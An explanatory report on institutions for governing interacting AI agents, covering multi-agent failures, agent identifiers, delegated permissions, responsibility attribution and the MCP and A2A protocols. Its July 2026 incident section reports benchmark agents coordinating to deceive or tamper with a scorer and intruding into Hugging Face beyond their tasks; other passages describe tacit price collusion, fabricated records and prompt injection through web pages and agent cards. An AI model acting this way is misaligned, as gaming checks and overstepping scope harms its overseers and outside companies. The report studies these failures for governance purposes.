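# Institutions for Governing Interacting AI Agents and Their Relations with Human Societies

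## How AI agents interact, and what an institution must do to govern them

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as calling software tools, sending messages or spending money, with little step-by-step human direction. Most current agents run on a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots. Software around the model turns its text into actions and feeds back the results, which the agent uses to plan its next step. Businesses use agents to write code, answer customers, process insurance claims and negotiate with suppliers. As customers and suppliers adopt agents too, the agents interact with one another, and some of these interactions cause harm that no single agent's owner intended or could have prevented. Institutions that might govern these interactions include identity registries, standards bodies, courts, insurers, regulators and treaties.

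AI agents still have limited dealings with other organisations' agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026), a study the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, draws on consultations in mid-2026 with online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and startups. It found that companies own many agents but rarely connect them on purpose. Customer-facing agents mostly work within narrow limits, and a typical exchange between two of them is a single hand-off. Negotiating agents already bargain with Walmart's suppliers, for instance, but people still negotiate on the suppliers' behalf. This is changing largely because consumers' personal agents have begun to use customer-service systems designed for people.

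### One task, several agents

Reid and colleagues describe a contractor who asks an employer's all-purpose chatbot to book a trip to a conference in Sydney the following week, with two nights in a hotel near the venue. The chatbot is an agent that can look up the dates and location. It sends a plain-text request to a second agent, which handles bookings. The request is accurate but omits the departure city and fare class. The booking agent assumes that the contractor, like most of the company's travellers, is an executive leaving from head office, and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport.

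The employer is the principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts. It is also the deployer, because it put the agents to work. The developer is whoever built the agent or the model inside it, often a different company. If the chatbot had given the flight to one agent and the hotel to another, it would have acted as an orchestrator. A delegation chain is the sequence of hand-offs from the principal to the agent that finally acts. On a real trip, the chain might also pass through an airline's sales agent and a bank's payment agent.

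A form with compulsory fields would have prevented the mistake, because the booking agent would have found the departure airport blank, stopped and asked. Cemri and colleagues, cited by Reid and colleagues, traced roughly one in three failures of multi-agent systems to poor coordination between agents, including failures to ask for clarification. The employer could impose such a form, though, only because it controlled both agents.

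### Crowds, collectives and group agents

A multi-agent system consists of several agents whose actions affect one another, whether or not they share an owner. Agents can influence each other without exchanging messages, for example by editing the same file or reacting to the same price. An AI collective is a set of interacting agents that produces joint outcomes, and it need not have any goals of its own. The chatbot and the booking agent jointly produced a wrong ticket, although the pair had no goal of producing one.

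The philosopher Christian List argues that some collectives, such as companies, courts and states, can be agents in their own right, over and above their members. *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (List, 2021) defines an agent as something that has representations of how things are, goals for how it would like them to be, and a capacity to act on its surroundings in pursuit of those goals. A collective that meets all these conditions is a group agent. A firm can meet them through its accounts, its targets and the staff who carry out its decisions. The pedestrians on a street at a given moment do not meet them. On List's view, workers on strike and villagers who maintain a public good together are not group agents either. They coordinate and may share intentions, but the individuals remain the agents.

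List defends treating companies as agents against the objection that talk of what a company "wants" is shorthand for what its managers want. If social scientists cannot make sense of a firm's behaviour without treating the firm as an agent, they have a provisional reason to accept that it is one, just as physicists accept gravity because they need it in their explanations. This test is hard to meet, because impressive joint results are not enough if a description of the members alone could explain them.

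Rules for a crowd have to work on its members and whatever connects them, while rules for a group agent might also address the group itself, as the law does when it treats a company as a legal person. In an interview with Franklin and Rachman (2026), in *Q&A*, List called the corporation a template for thinking about AI but cautioned that not all of it carries over. A court can seize a company's assets, but he left open what the equivalent would be for an AI system.

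### How interaction goes wrong

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) sorts the failures of multi-agent systems by the agents' objectives and whether people want them to cooperate. Miscoordination occurs when agents with the same objective fail to work together, as in the Sydney booking. Conflict occurs when agents with different objectives fail to cooperate and leave everyone worse off. For example, several companies' agents might book appointments from one limited pool, each reserving more slots than it needs as a precaution. Slots then go unused while customers wait, even though each agent has acted sensibly for its own principal.

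Agents collude when they cooperate where people wanted them to compete. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), a summary of the Gradient Institute's study, illustrates this with two sellers' agents. One raises its price by a dollar, the other matches the rise instead of undercutting it, and both keep raising their prices. The agents never communicate, and neither seller asked for this. Economists call this pattern tacit collusion, in which sellers keep prices above the competitive level without any agreement.

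Errors can also spread among agents, whatever their objectives. Reid and colleagues recount a case from AI Village, a public experiment in which agents built on several companies' models share files and a group chat. In mid-2025, one agent referred to a list of 93 contacts that did not exist. A second agent, asked to look it up, created an empty file with a name that implied 93 entries. Other agents then treated the file as proof that the list was real. Four agents searched for the list over four days, each spending more than eight hours on it, while people repeatedly told them that it did not exist. The error spread even though the agents used models from different companies, a mix commonly recommended to guard against shared errors.

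Tests of single agents miss such failures because there may be no faulty agent to find. The chatbot summarised the trip accurately, and the booking agent's assumptions were usually right, so both could have passed individual tests. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) defines emergent behaviour as behaviour of a whole system that nobody can deduce from its components, because it arises through their interaction. Emergent harm arises in the same way, and nobody can trace it to a fault in any one agent. It often takes many rounds of interaction to develop, so a test that ends after one question and answer can miss it.

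As a remedy, Reid and colleagues propose testing the assembled system in a controlled setting, over many rounds, with deliberate faults at the hand-offs between agents. This takes substantial resources. Ten agents that can each be in ten states have ten billion joint states, and testers must repeat every run because the same starting point can lead to different outcomes. The agents also adapt to one another during the test. Current methods therefore use simplified simulations, and Reid and colleagues see a wide gap between these and real deployments.

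### The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face

An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 left an unusually detailed record of how a large group of agents behaved. The main outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI's premises for a total of six days.

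OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on a benchmark that tests whether an agent can exploit a specified flaw in software. It intended each agent to work in isolation. Some tasks were impossible by mistake, and the agents assigned to them began to look for other ways to get a passing score. While looking, they found signs of other agents in their shared infrastructure, and on 8 July one of them set up a message board there. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had joined. By the end of 13 July, roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files.

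Agents first used the board to ask for help, then to organise joint projects, most of which were attempts to deceive or tamper with the benchmark's automated scorer. One agent became the main coordinator, and METR estimates that it sent about 10 per cent of all assignments on the board during its active periods. Recipients often delegated further, and 9 of 30 randomly sampled agents had at some point received work that traced back to the coordinator. On 11 July the agents turned to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 700 agents joined the intrusion, although METR found reasoning in their records that it was outside their assigned tasks. They seem to have been looking for information on how the scorer worked.

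The agents already had a way to produce the answers to their tasks, but they undertook the whole effort because they assumed the scorer would check how each agent had reached its answer. METR understands that OpenAI had never implemented that check. As with the 93 contacts, a whole group organised its work around a false belief, this time on a far larger scale and to the detriment of an outside company.

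In Hammond and colleagues' terms, this was closest to collusion, since the agents cooperated where OpenAI wanted them to work separately. It is harder to say whether the group was also a group agent. The agents shared information on the board, many pursued a common objective, and the coordinator turned that objective into action by assigning work, which looks like List's conditions. But each agent stuck on an impossible task had its own reason to want a way around the scorer, and List's villagers also cooperate for shared benefits without becoming one agent. The best evidence for a group-level description is that some agents ran experiments that risked failing their own task to produce information for the others, which an agent concerned only with its own score would have had little reason to do. METR did not set out to test for group agency, and a few days of activity cannot settle the question.

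METR's account also has limits. Its count of messages comes from a copy of the board and is more reliable than its estimates of what the messages were about, which relied on automated classification. Investigators relied on AI agents, which METR describes as often unreliable, to read much of the roughly 1,300 long transcripts. OpenAI could redact non-public information, though METR states that no redaction mattered to its conclusions except where its report notes otherwise. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000, for the analysis. It also acknowledges that not wanting to discourage other companies from inviting investigators affected some of its drafting decisions.

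### Where one organisation's control ends

Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three tiers by the least governance that any two interacting agents share. Under singular governance, one organisation controls every agent. Under federated governance, several organisations place agents in a shared environment and accept common rules, which they negotiate among themselves or take from a marketplace operator. In open environments, agents meet unknown counterparties on the internet with no shared authority.

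Four practices of ordinary governance weaken as agents move through these tiers. Attribution assigns responsibility for an outcome to the agents and principals that caused it. Authorisation ensures that each agent acts within a mandate from its principal. Oversight lets people see what agents are doing and intervene. Evaluation determines whether a system is fit for its purpose. The table, which follows Reid and colleagues, lists what weakens each practice.

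| Practice | One organisation's agents | Agents of known partners | The open internet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | The deployer can log every hand-off, but some harm has no single decisive step | Each partner holds its own logs, and these do not join up by default | Many agents carry no verifiable identity, and nobody can compel them to |
| Authorisation | One agent may treat another's unapproved request as approved | A mistaken deal commits an outside party, so the principal cannot reverse it alone | An agent that copied itself could go on running with no principal and no authority able to stop it |
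| Oversight | Agents act faster than people can review | No partner can see a pattern that runs across everyone's agents | Agents' messages may drift into forms that people cannot read |
| Evaluation | The deployer can test the whole system, at a cost | No partner can run the others' agents in its own tests | Counterparties may hide what they can do, and conditions change after the test |

The same mistake is more serious between companies than within one. In another of Reid and colleagues' examples, a company authorises its agent to spend up to $20,000 on server hardware, then notices the error and lowers the limit to $10,000. The agent checked its authority only once, when negotiations opened days earlier, and closes a deal above the new limit. A manager could cancel an order between two departments of one firm, but here the seller has a commitment to rely on, so the buyer must turn to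 the marketplace's dispute process. Either a fresh check just before the deal or a cooling-off period would have caught the problem, but only the marketplace can impose a cooling-off period on both sides.

Deployers therefore cannot supply the remedies alone. In a federated system, the participants need shared identities, joint tests and someone to monitor the agent population as a whole. On the open internet, a deployer can either restrict its agent to a few harmless actions or let it deal only with agents that meet the same voluntary standards. Reid and colleagues call the latter polycentric governance, in which several independent authorities operate in one domain, and they judge its infrastructure largely immature. Much of what they describe for this tier, including agents capturing the registries meant to check them, is a projection of events that nobody has yet observed at scale.

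Reid and colleagues compare federated governance to a flight from Sydney to Singapore, which is routine because both countries' regulators work within rules from the International Civil Aviation Organization. The comparison shows why separate authorities need common rules, but it fits the number and identity of agents less well. An airliner is expensive, long-lived and easy to recognise, while one specification can produce thousands of short-lived agents that share the same flaw.

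The tiers are also less stable than they appear. A company that believes it is serving human customers moves into a higher tier, without deciding to, as soon as one of them sends an agent instead. In the July incident, OpenAI was in the scheme's most favourable position, with authority over every agent involved, but that authority did not reveal which agents had found a way to reach one another.

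### Institutions and their jobs

When no single organisation can govern an interaction, the parties need an institution. Elinor Ostrom, a political economist who studied how fishers, farmers and herders manage shared resources, defined institutions in *Governing the Commons* (1990) as sets of working rules that people use, monitor and enforce. These rules determine who may decide, which actions are open to whom, what information participants must provide and what each participant stands to gain or lose. By this definition, a code of conduct that nobody enforces is not an institution. An organisation such as a standards body or a court is one means of making rules work.

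Ostrom distinguished three levels of rules. Operational rules govern everyday conduct. In a marketplace for agents, an operational rule might let a buyer cancel a purchase within an hour. Collective-choice rules determine how participants make and change operational rules, such as whether the marketplace operator can shorten the cancellation period on its own or must consult the sellers first. Constitutional rules determine who takes part in those decisions and how the body that makes them is formed. Ostrom observed that rules at the deeper levels usually take more time and effort to change.

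Agents can produce operational rules by themselves. METR reports that the agents on the July message board developed conventions such as HOLD, VETO and STOP to manage their joint work. OpenAI had no part in making those rules, which helped organise conduct it had never authorised. Order within a population of agents is therefore weak evidence that people govern it. The important question is whether the people who bear the consequences have some control at the collective-choice and constitutional levels. Ostrom's cases offer limited guidance here, because the fishers and farmers who made the rules also lived under them and expected to deal with one another again the next season.

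An institution for interacting agents must identify agents, set rules, monitor conduct, penalise breaches and compensate those who are harmed. Identification links an agent to a responsible person or organisation. Without that link, an agent that breaks a rule can return under another name. Reid and colleagues report that security researchers could establish only about 17,000 human principals behind the more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.

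Setting rules requires someone with the authority to bind all the participants, and open environments have no one with that authority. The rules must also work at the agents' speed. Reid and colleagues suggest borrowing the stock market's circuit breaker, a rule that automatically slows or halts activity when a measurement crosses a threshold, though they concede that choosing the threshold is difficult. Monitoring has to cover interactions as well as individual agents, so competitors may have to hand over records they would rather keep private.

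The threat of sanctions such as dismissal or a lawsuit restrains an employee, but an agent with a temporary identity has no career or savings to lose. An institution can instead remove the agent's access or penalise a principal who has something to lose. After months of similar fabrications, AI Village banned the agent that had invented the contact list, but the ban applied only on its own platform.

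A deployer's internal controls, like logs and shutdown powers, may limit damage, but they do not compensate outsiders such as Hugging Face. Partners in a federated system can agree in advance who will bear a loss, but strangers on the open internet have no such agreement. When harm emerges from many reasonable actions, there may also be no wrongdoer to pay for it, a problem that List calls a responsibility gap.

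## Tracing an action to an agent and its owner

Before a marketplace can ban an agent or a court can make its principal pay, someone must link the harmful act to the agent and its principal. Ordinary login records often can't establish this link, because if a customer shares a password with an agent, the shop sees only the customer's account and cannot tell which of them placed an order. An agent identifier is a verifiable credential meant to solve this problem. It identifies the agent and links it to a responsible person or organisation.

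*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) compares such identifiers to an aircraft's tail number, which can be used to look up that plane's maintenance and incident history. The paper proposes giving an identifier to each instance, roughly one running copy of a system with its own user and history. Identifying only the model would not be specific enough, because two instances of the same model may have different instructions, or an attacker may have hijacked one of them.

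### How a counterparty checks an identifier

The proposed designs borrow from the certificates that browsers use to check websites, and a check could work in four steps. The deployer creates a pair of cryptographic keys for the agent. The private key, kept secret by the deployer, is used to create digital signatures that anyone can check with the public key. A registry lists the public key with a unique identifier and details such as the deployer's name and any past incidents. An issuer then verifies a person's or company's legal identity and signs a credential stating that this party answers for the agent with that key. When the agent approaches a seller, the seller sends it a fresh random number to sign. The seller checks the agent's signature and the issuer's, and checks the registry to see whether anyone has revoked the key or the credential.

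*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "identity binding" for linking an agent to a legal identity. The link gives an injured party somewhere to start, even when the named person is only partly at fault, much as a number plate leads to a car's registered keeper.

An attacker could try to alter a credential in transit, forge one in an issuer's name, or attach a genuine credential to a different agent. Chan and colleagues (2024) argue that existing technology can counter all three: encrypted connections protect the credential in transit, the issuer's signature exposes forgeries, and a cryptographic link between the credential and each of the agent's outputs exposes a credential attached to the wrong agent. But cryptography cannot make the issuer trustworthy. Chan and colleagues cite TRUSTe, which certified websites' privacy policies but often carried out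 none of the checks it claimed to make. One study found that the sites TRUSTe certified were significantly less trustworthy than those it did not.

An agent's name also has to work across companies. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a local identifier, meaningful only within one organisation's systems, from a global one that anyone on the internet can refer to. The agent's home organisation can map the global identifier to the local one and confirm that the agent exists.

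The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is trying to adapt existing standards to agents. Its concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) lists candidates such as OAuth, which lets a user grant software limited access to an account, and SPIFFE, which issues cryptographic identities to running programs. Much of the paper consists of questions, such as whether an agent's identity should last for one task or longer, how to issue and revoke its keys, and how to tie its actions to a human authorisation.

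The paper drew more than 600 responses, and in October 2026 NIST published ten design tenets based on them. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, the tenets treat each agent as an accountable identity, separate from the people it works for and traceable to whoever launched it. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not meet every tenet. It has also not yet held its demonstrations, so the project has produced no evidence that the design works.

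### Passing authority down a chain

Even with a verified identity, an agent needs a permission from its principal to establish what it may do, and each further agent in the delegation chain needs one from the agent before it.

Suppose a school tells its assistant agent to buy 30 laptops that can run its exam software, for at most $15,000, by Friday. The assistant passes the job to a purchasing agent at another company. After accepting an offer, the purchasing agent asks a payment agent at a third company to pay the seller. Each agent's permission is narrower than the previous agent's and expires sooner.

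| Hand-off | Permission | Expiry | What the record must preserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| School to assistant | Buy 30 suitable laptops for up to $15,000, using approved agents | Friday, 5 pm | The instruction and the employee who gave it |
| Assistant to purchasing agent | Collect quotes and accept one offer of up to $15,000 | Thursday, 5 pm | The specification as the assistant passed it on, with a link to the school's instruction |
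| Purchasing agent to payment agent | Pay $14,200 once, to one named seller, for one order | Ten minutes after issue | The accepted offer, with a link to the assistant's request |

Before paying, the payment agent follows the signatures back to the school and confirms that every permission fits within the one above it. If the purchasing agent had asked it to pay $16,000, the payment agent would have refused without judging whether the laptops were worth the money. One of NIST's tenets is likewise to separate what an agent is allowed to do from what it decides to attempt.

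If the school cancels on Wednesday, it revokes the assistant's permission, and the two permissions below it should stop working too. The payment agent can ensure this by checking the status of all three immediately before it pays, a step that was missing from the server purchase described earlier. Short expiry times also help if the registry is unreachable, but a cancelled permission still works until it expires.

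An ordinary OAuth token cannot carry this whole history. Chan and colleagues point out that it applies to a single service and does not link a sub-agent to the agent that created it. A NIST post of August 2026, summarised in @IT's *ヒューマン・イン・ザ・ループ万能説崩壊 NISTが提唱するAIエージェント運用のあるべき姿*, describes some additions. Transaction Tokens carry details of the original authorisation along a series of calls, and the DPoP extension makes a stolen token harder for someone else to use. NIST also warns against asking a person to approve every step, because people start to approve constant requests by reflex. It prefers an approved plan that limits in advance what the agent may do.

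The hand-off records must remain reliable even when participants want to shift the blame. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026), an audit system for groups of software agents and robots, requires each message to contain its author, its content, references to the earlier messages it acts on, the effect the author undertakes to bring about, and a signature. In the school's case, the purchasing agent's message would name the payment, cite the assistant's request and the seller's offer, and commit the agent to ensuring that the seller receives $14,200. The record must also include the permission and its expiry time, or nobody could check whether the payment was authorised.

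Audita protects batches of messages with a cryptographic fingerprint that every party holds, so nobody can later change or delete a message unnoticed. If the laptops turn out not to run the exam software, an investigator can compare the messages and find where the requirement disappeared. Perhaps the assistant left it out of its request, much as in the Sydney booking.

### Where identifiers fail

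Copying an agent costs almost nothing, so one person can pose as many. In what security researchers call a Sybil attack, someone creates many false identities to undermine a system such as an online vote. Chan and colleagues mention a man who defrauded Spotify of millions of dollars by generating music and streaming it from fake accounts. *A Novel Zero-Trust Identity Framework for Agentic AI* (2025) would give every copied agent its own identifier, which would let investigators tell copies apart but would not limit how many there are. Tying every identifier to a verified legal person would make false identities more expensive, although someone who can register companies cheaply could avoid part of that expense.

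Links between parent and child agents can also help trace an action. In a scenario from the 2024 paper by Chan and colleagues, a user's agent creates sub-agents through several deployers to make scam calls, and the police use the links to trace one call back to the user. But a user can break a link by copying one agent's inputs by hand into a new agent.

A signature proves only that the signer controls a key. A deployer can replace or retrain the model behind an agent and keep the same key, while the registry still shows test results for the old version. Chan and colleagues therefore want a new system identifier whenever the model changes, with a link to the old one. This relies on deployers to report changes, and ordinary documentation practices give little reason to expect that they will. By April 2024, OpenAI had released several new versions of GPT-4 without updating the model's system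 card, the document that describes its properties and tests. An agent's behaviour can also change through its instructions or memory while the model stays the same.

Short expiry times limit what a thief can do with a stolen credential. Stealing an issuer's signing key is more serious, because the thief can make new credentials that pass every check. Help Net Security's *NIST and CISA finalize playbook to stop token theft and forgery* (2026) describes how foreign attackers used a stolen commercial signing key to forge access tokens for government email accounts and took more than 60,000 emails from one agency.

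An attacker may not need to steal an agent's credentials to misuse it. In a prompt injection, the agent reads hostile text, such as a hidden passage on a web page, treats it as an instruction, and then works for the attacker under its own valid identifier. Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* reports that Dominic Forrest of iProov, an identity-verification company, raised the same problem at an industry conference. He said an agent may hold a valid passkey even though nobody has verified what it intends to do.

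Many agents will not be in any registry. People can run agents on their own computers without a deployer to enrol them, and the NIST concept paper leaves external agents from untrusted sources out of its initial work. For people who run their own agents, Chan and colleagues suggest an automated service that would issue identifiers much as Let's Encrypt issues website certificates. Online services could also slow down agents that present no identifier, but an unregistered agent may be hard to recognise when it uses a website made for people. Registered users could also lend out their identifiers or buy goods for someone else, as some adults buy alcohol for minors.

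### Who acted and what caused the outcome

Even a perfect identifier only establishes who acted. The payment agent bought the school's laptops, but the mistake was in the specification, which it never saw. In the July 2026 intrusion, Hugging Face could have learned from identifiers that the agents belonged to OpenAI, but not what had prompted them to act.

The simplest automated method gives the log of a failed run to a language model, which names the agent and the step responsible. In 2025, Zhang, Yin and colleagues built the Who&When benchmark to test this on 184 logs of failed multi-agent runs. The best early methods identified the right agent in 53.5 per cent of cases and the right step in 14.2 per cent.

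When Du and Chen repeated the test in 2026 with Qwen2.5-72B, an openly available model, a judge that read the log step by step found the right agent in 51.1 per cent of cases and the right step in 30.4 per cent. A judge that repeatedly halved the log to narrow down the error found the right step more often, in 33.7 per cent of cases, but the right agent less often, in 41.8 per cent. Steps were easier to locate than in the original test, but both judges still missed most of them.

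The benchmark's answers are open to dispute because each log is labelled with only one agent at fault. Du and Chen found that in 58.7 per cent of the logs, a verifier or orchestrator that was not blamed had stayed silent through the decisive error. A judge that named the silent agent would lose marks even if the agent's silence had contributed to the failure.

### Grading shared causes

Audita allows several agents to share responsibility. The operator first defines the harmful outcome, for example a robot coming too close to a worker. The system discards any command whose effect never reached that outcome, then works out which changes to the remaining events would have prevented it. Where possible it reruns the incident with those changes to confirm the answer. Each agent receives a grade

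*responsibility* = 1 / (*c* + *w*),

where *c* is the number of events in a smallest set whose change would have averted the harm, and *w* is the number of other events that the calculation must hold fixed to show this. If an agent belongs to several such sets, its highest grade counts.

Suppose two controllers each order a robot arm to move while a worker is within reach, and either order alone would have injured the worker. A test that removes one event at a time would clear both controllers, because the injury still happens when only one order is cancelled. Audita finds that cancelling both orders prevents the injury. This set of cancelled orders contains two events and nothing else has to be held fixed, so each controller gets a grade of one half.

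If a safety lock had blocked the second order before it reached the arm, that order would have been pre-empted, and Audita would give it zero even if the log messages looked identical. For an omission, such as a supervising agent's failure to send a required halt command, the system treats the missing command as an event and reruns the incident with it included. If the worker is then unharmed, the omission was a cause.

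An agent can cause an incident without being at fault. Audita finds an agent culpable only if the agent's own recorded conduct broke a duty that someone registered in advance. When Du and Chen kept the causal facts fixed and changed only the standard of conduct, the finding of culpability changed in 69.8 per cent of cases. Whoever writes the duties therefore decides many of the findings before any incident happens. Du and Chen intend the findings as an input to courts and insurers, which have their own rules for dividing a loss.

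Another approach divides responsibility into shares. Mu and Najib (2026), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, consider two self-driving vehicles that approach an icy junction and fail to brake, making a crash certain. Had they braked, the first would still have had a 0.2 probability of failing to stop, and the second 0.6. Since a crash happens only if both fail to stop, its probability would have been 0.6 if only the second had braked, 0.2 if only the first had, and 0.12 if both had.

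Their method uses the Shapley value, a formula from game theory that takes every order in which the participants could join and averages how much risk each one adds. The first vehicle's share is ½(0.6 − 0.12) + ½(1 − 0.2) = 0.64. The second's is ½(0.2 − 0.12) + ½(1 − 0.6) = 0.24. The shares add up to 0.88, the part of the risk that the two could have avoided, and the first vehicle bears more because its brakes were more likely to work. Audita's grades need not add up to a fixed total, so an insurer could not use them directly to split a bill.

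### How well Audita performed

Du and Chen tested Audita on a group of language-model agents solving school mathematics problems, into which they deliberately introduced faults. The group had a planner, three solvers, an aggregator that combined the solvers' answers, and a verifier. In 138 of the 145 incidents with a wrong outcome, a solver and the aggregator were jointly responsible. Du and Chen measured how far each method's grades were from the correct ones, so a perfect score is zero. Audita scored 0.159 without seeing the right answers to the problems, compared with 0.589 for a language-model judge and 0.223 for a method based on the Shapley value.

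Audita was also tested in a simulated facility with several robots, using accident patterns drawn from 42 public records. Its attribution of responsibility exactly matched the correct answer in every pattern, including those with shared causes, pre-empted commands and omissions. In 300 accidents that were nobody's fault, it assigned responsibility to no one. The language-model judges named a culprit in every run, even though their instructions allowed them to answer "none".

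These results are somewhat biased towards Audita, because the correct grades in the mathematics test are based on the same theory of responsibility that the system applies. They show that Audita computes this kind of responsibility well, but not that a court would accept the definition. On the Who&When logs, which nobody can rerun, a reduced version of Audita named the right agent in only 40.8 per cent of cases, slightly less often than the ordinary judges did.

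In the tests, the signed record protected innocent agents from forged evidence. When Du and Chen forged entries in an unsigned copy of the log, they framed an innocent agent in all 450 attempts, but the same forgeries did not change Audita's verdict. An insider with a valid key could still arrange events to make a blameless agent an actual cause of the harm, and did so in all 600 trials. Audita never found that agent culpable, because it had broken no duty.

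The assumptions are harder to satisfy outside the laboratory. Exact reruns require fixed models and controlled software, but many companies rent models that give varying answers. The system also assumes that nobody steals a key and that agents influence one another only through recorded messages. When the researchers moved 31 per cent of the coordination off the record, Audita missed some of the responsibility but still blamed no innocent agent. Such a record would also miss a channel like the OpenAI agents' improvised message board. The number of those agents would be a problem too, because the exact calculation can handle only about eight candidate causes in one second, and each additional candidate doubles the work.

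### Accountability without a public name

Mandatory identifiers could allow people to be tracked through their agents. If a person's agent shows the same identifier to shops, clinics and political groups, those organisations can combine their records and learn a great deal about its owner, much as advertisers do with browser cookies. They may not need a name, since times and activities can be enough to identify someone. Chan and colleagues warn that governments could force deployers to reveal who is behind an agent, and that companies could use the data to rank users and unfairly deny some of them service. Attackers could also use a leaked log to find valuable targets. People who depend on anonymity, such as whistleblowers, would be most at risk.

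Defenders reply that an agent can prove someone is accountable for it without telling everyone it deals with who that person is. Chan and colleagues describe a credential that might reveal only that a real person is responsible. A trusted intermediary would hold the name and release it under set conditions, as internet providers can share customer details in a criminal investigation. The laptop seller could then confirm that a verified buyer is responsible for the order without learning which employee placed it.

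This reply answers the objection to disclosing names better than the objection to tracking. An agent that shows the same nameless identifier everywhere can still be tracked. If it used a different identifier with each counterparty, two marketplaces it had cheated could not discover on their own that the same agent was responsible. They would have to ask the intermediary, which would become a target for thieves and governments. Chan and colleagues leave open who may request the intermediary's records and on what grounds.

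The case for requiring identifiers is strongest where an agent can do serious harm. Chan and colleagues (2024) recommend only limited experiments with identifiers and single out large financial transactions and services that let agents contact people. They would include a user's identity in the credential only in high-stakes settings, such as work on critical infrastructure. They would still let agents without identifiers use services, perhaps at a slower rate.

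## Standards bodies and the protocols agents use to communicate

When the school's assistant passes its laptop order to another company's purchasing agent, the two agents need a common way to describe the job and report on it. A protocol is a shared technical specification for how agents find, address and exchange messages with tools or other agents. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, released the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in 2024 to connect agents to tools and data. Google released the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) in April 2025 so that one agent could delegate work to another. Many competing companies have adopted both, which gives the people who write the protocols unusual influence over how agents deal with one another.

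### What MCP and A2A specify

In MCP, an application built around a language model connects to servers, programs that offer it data and tools. A laptop seller might run a server with a tool for checking stock. The buyer's agent requests the list of tools, reads their descriptions and calls the one it needs in a fixed message format. Since July 2026, every request sent over the web must also name the operation and the tool in its header, the part that network equipment reads first. The Model Context Protocol project (2026) explained that this lets a company route or limit calls without reading the rest of each request.

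A2A lets an agent work with another agent whose model, memory and plans are hidden. It standardises four objects (Ghumare, *A2A v1.0*, 2026). An agent card is a public file that describes an agent's skills, where to reach it and how to log in. A task is a unit of work with its own number and status. Messages carry instructions and questions, and an artifact is the finished product. The school's assistant would read the purchasing agent's card, send the specification, receive a task number, and then watch the status change from "working" to "completed" or "failed".

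An agent can also pause a task by setting its status to "input required" if it lacks information, or "authorisation required" if it lacks permission. An agent in the middle of a delegation chain can pass a request for permission up to its own client. In the Sydney booking, "input required" would have given the booking agent a standard way to ask for the departure airport. The agent would still have had to notice that the airport was missing, because A2A does not define which details a flight booking needs.

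### What they leave open

Neither protocol can ensure that an agent describes itself truthfully. The Model Context Protocol specification says that developers should distrust a tool's description of its own behaviour unless it comes from a trusted server, and that the protocol "cannot enforce" its security principles. For instance, a server can label a tool as read-only or destructive, but the labels are optional. Clients should treat an unlabelled tool as potentially destructive, but the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog says that many servers omit the labels and that clients vary in how strictly they apply this default.

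A2A lets an agent's operator sign its card, which proves that nobody has altered the card since. Ghumare describes an attack in which someone copies a trusted agent's card and changes only the address, so that work goes to the attacker. A client that checks signatures can catch this. The card's description can also contain a prompt injection, and a signature doesn't protect against one the signer wrote. The client still has to decide whether to trust the organisation behind the key.

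Neither protocol covers fair dealing. A purchasing agent could recommend whichever laptops earned it the highest commission and still send valid messages. Neither protocol provides redress either. Once an A2A task is "completed", any further message to it produces an error, so a school with unsuitable laptops must open a new task or complain elsewhere. Payment runs through a separate system, the Agent Payments Protocol. According to the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026), this system can capture cryptographic evidence that a user agreed to a purchase. That evidence would help to settle a dispute, but someone outside the protocol must hear the case.

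The omissions have a practical explanation, since competitors can agree on a message format much more easily than on what counts as a fair price. A protocol that defined both might have had fewer users.

### Who controls the protocols

Both protocols now belong to the Agentic AI Foundation. The Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects, created it in December 2025, and Anthropic donated MCP at the launch. A2A, which Google had already given to the Linux Foundation, joined on 17 August 2026. According to the announcement of MCP's move (Model Context Protocol, 2025), the new foundation's board decides on budgets, members and new projects, while the projects keep control of their technical direction.

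Under the Model Context Protocol governance rules, a group of core maintainers meets every two weeks to vote on proposed changes. Two lead maintainers can veto any decision, and they appoint and remove the core maintainers. Everyone serves as an individual, and no company has a reserved seat. By contrast, a steering committee of eight companies, including Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business, AWS, governed A2A before its move, according to a note by Lossless Group.

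In Ostrom's terms, the maintainers hold the power at the collective-choice level, and the two lead maintainers hold much of it. For example, one of them, Delimarsky, both proposed and sponsored the policy that now gives users at least twelve months' notice before MCP drops a feature (*Specification Feature Lifecycle and Deprecation Policy*, 2026).

### The other standards bodies

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains the internet's core protocols, developed many of the parts used in MCP and A2A, including their rules for authorisation and signatures. Its work on agents themselves is less settled. Anyone can submit a draft, which has no official standing and expires after six months. Trujillo's draft *Agent-to-Agent Trust, Identity, and Verifiable Provenance* (2026) would have a certificate authority vouch for each agent and record which agent created which. Another draft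 proposes credentials that would let an A2A agent disclose only part of its card.

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops web standards, has hosted an AI Agent Protocol Community Group since 2025. Anyone can join for free, but the group's reports are not W3C standards unless a formal working group takes them up.

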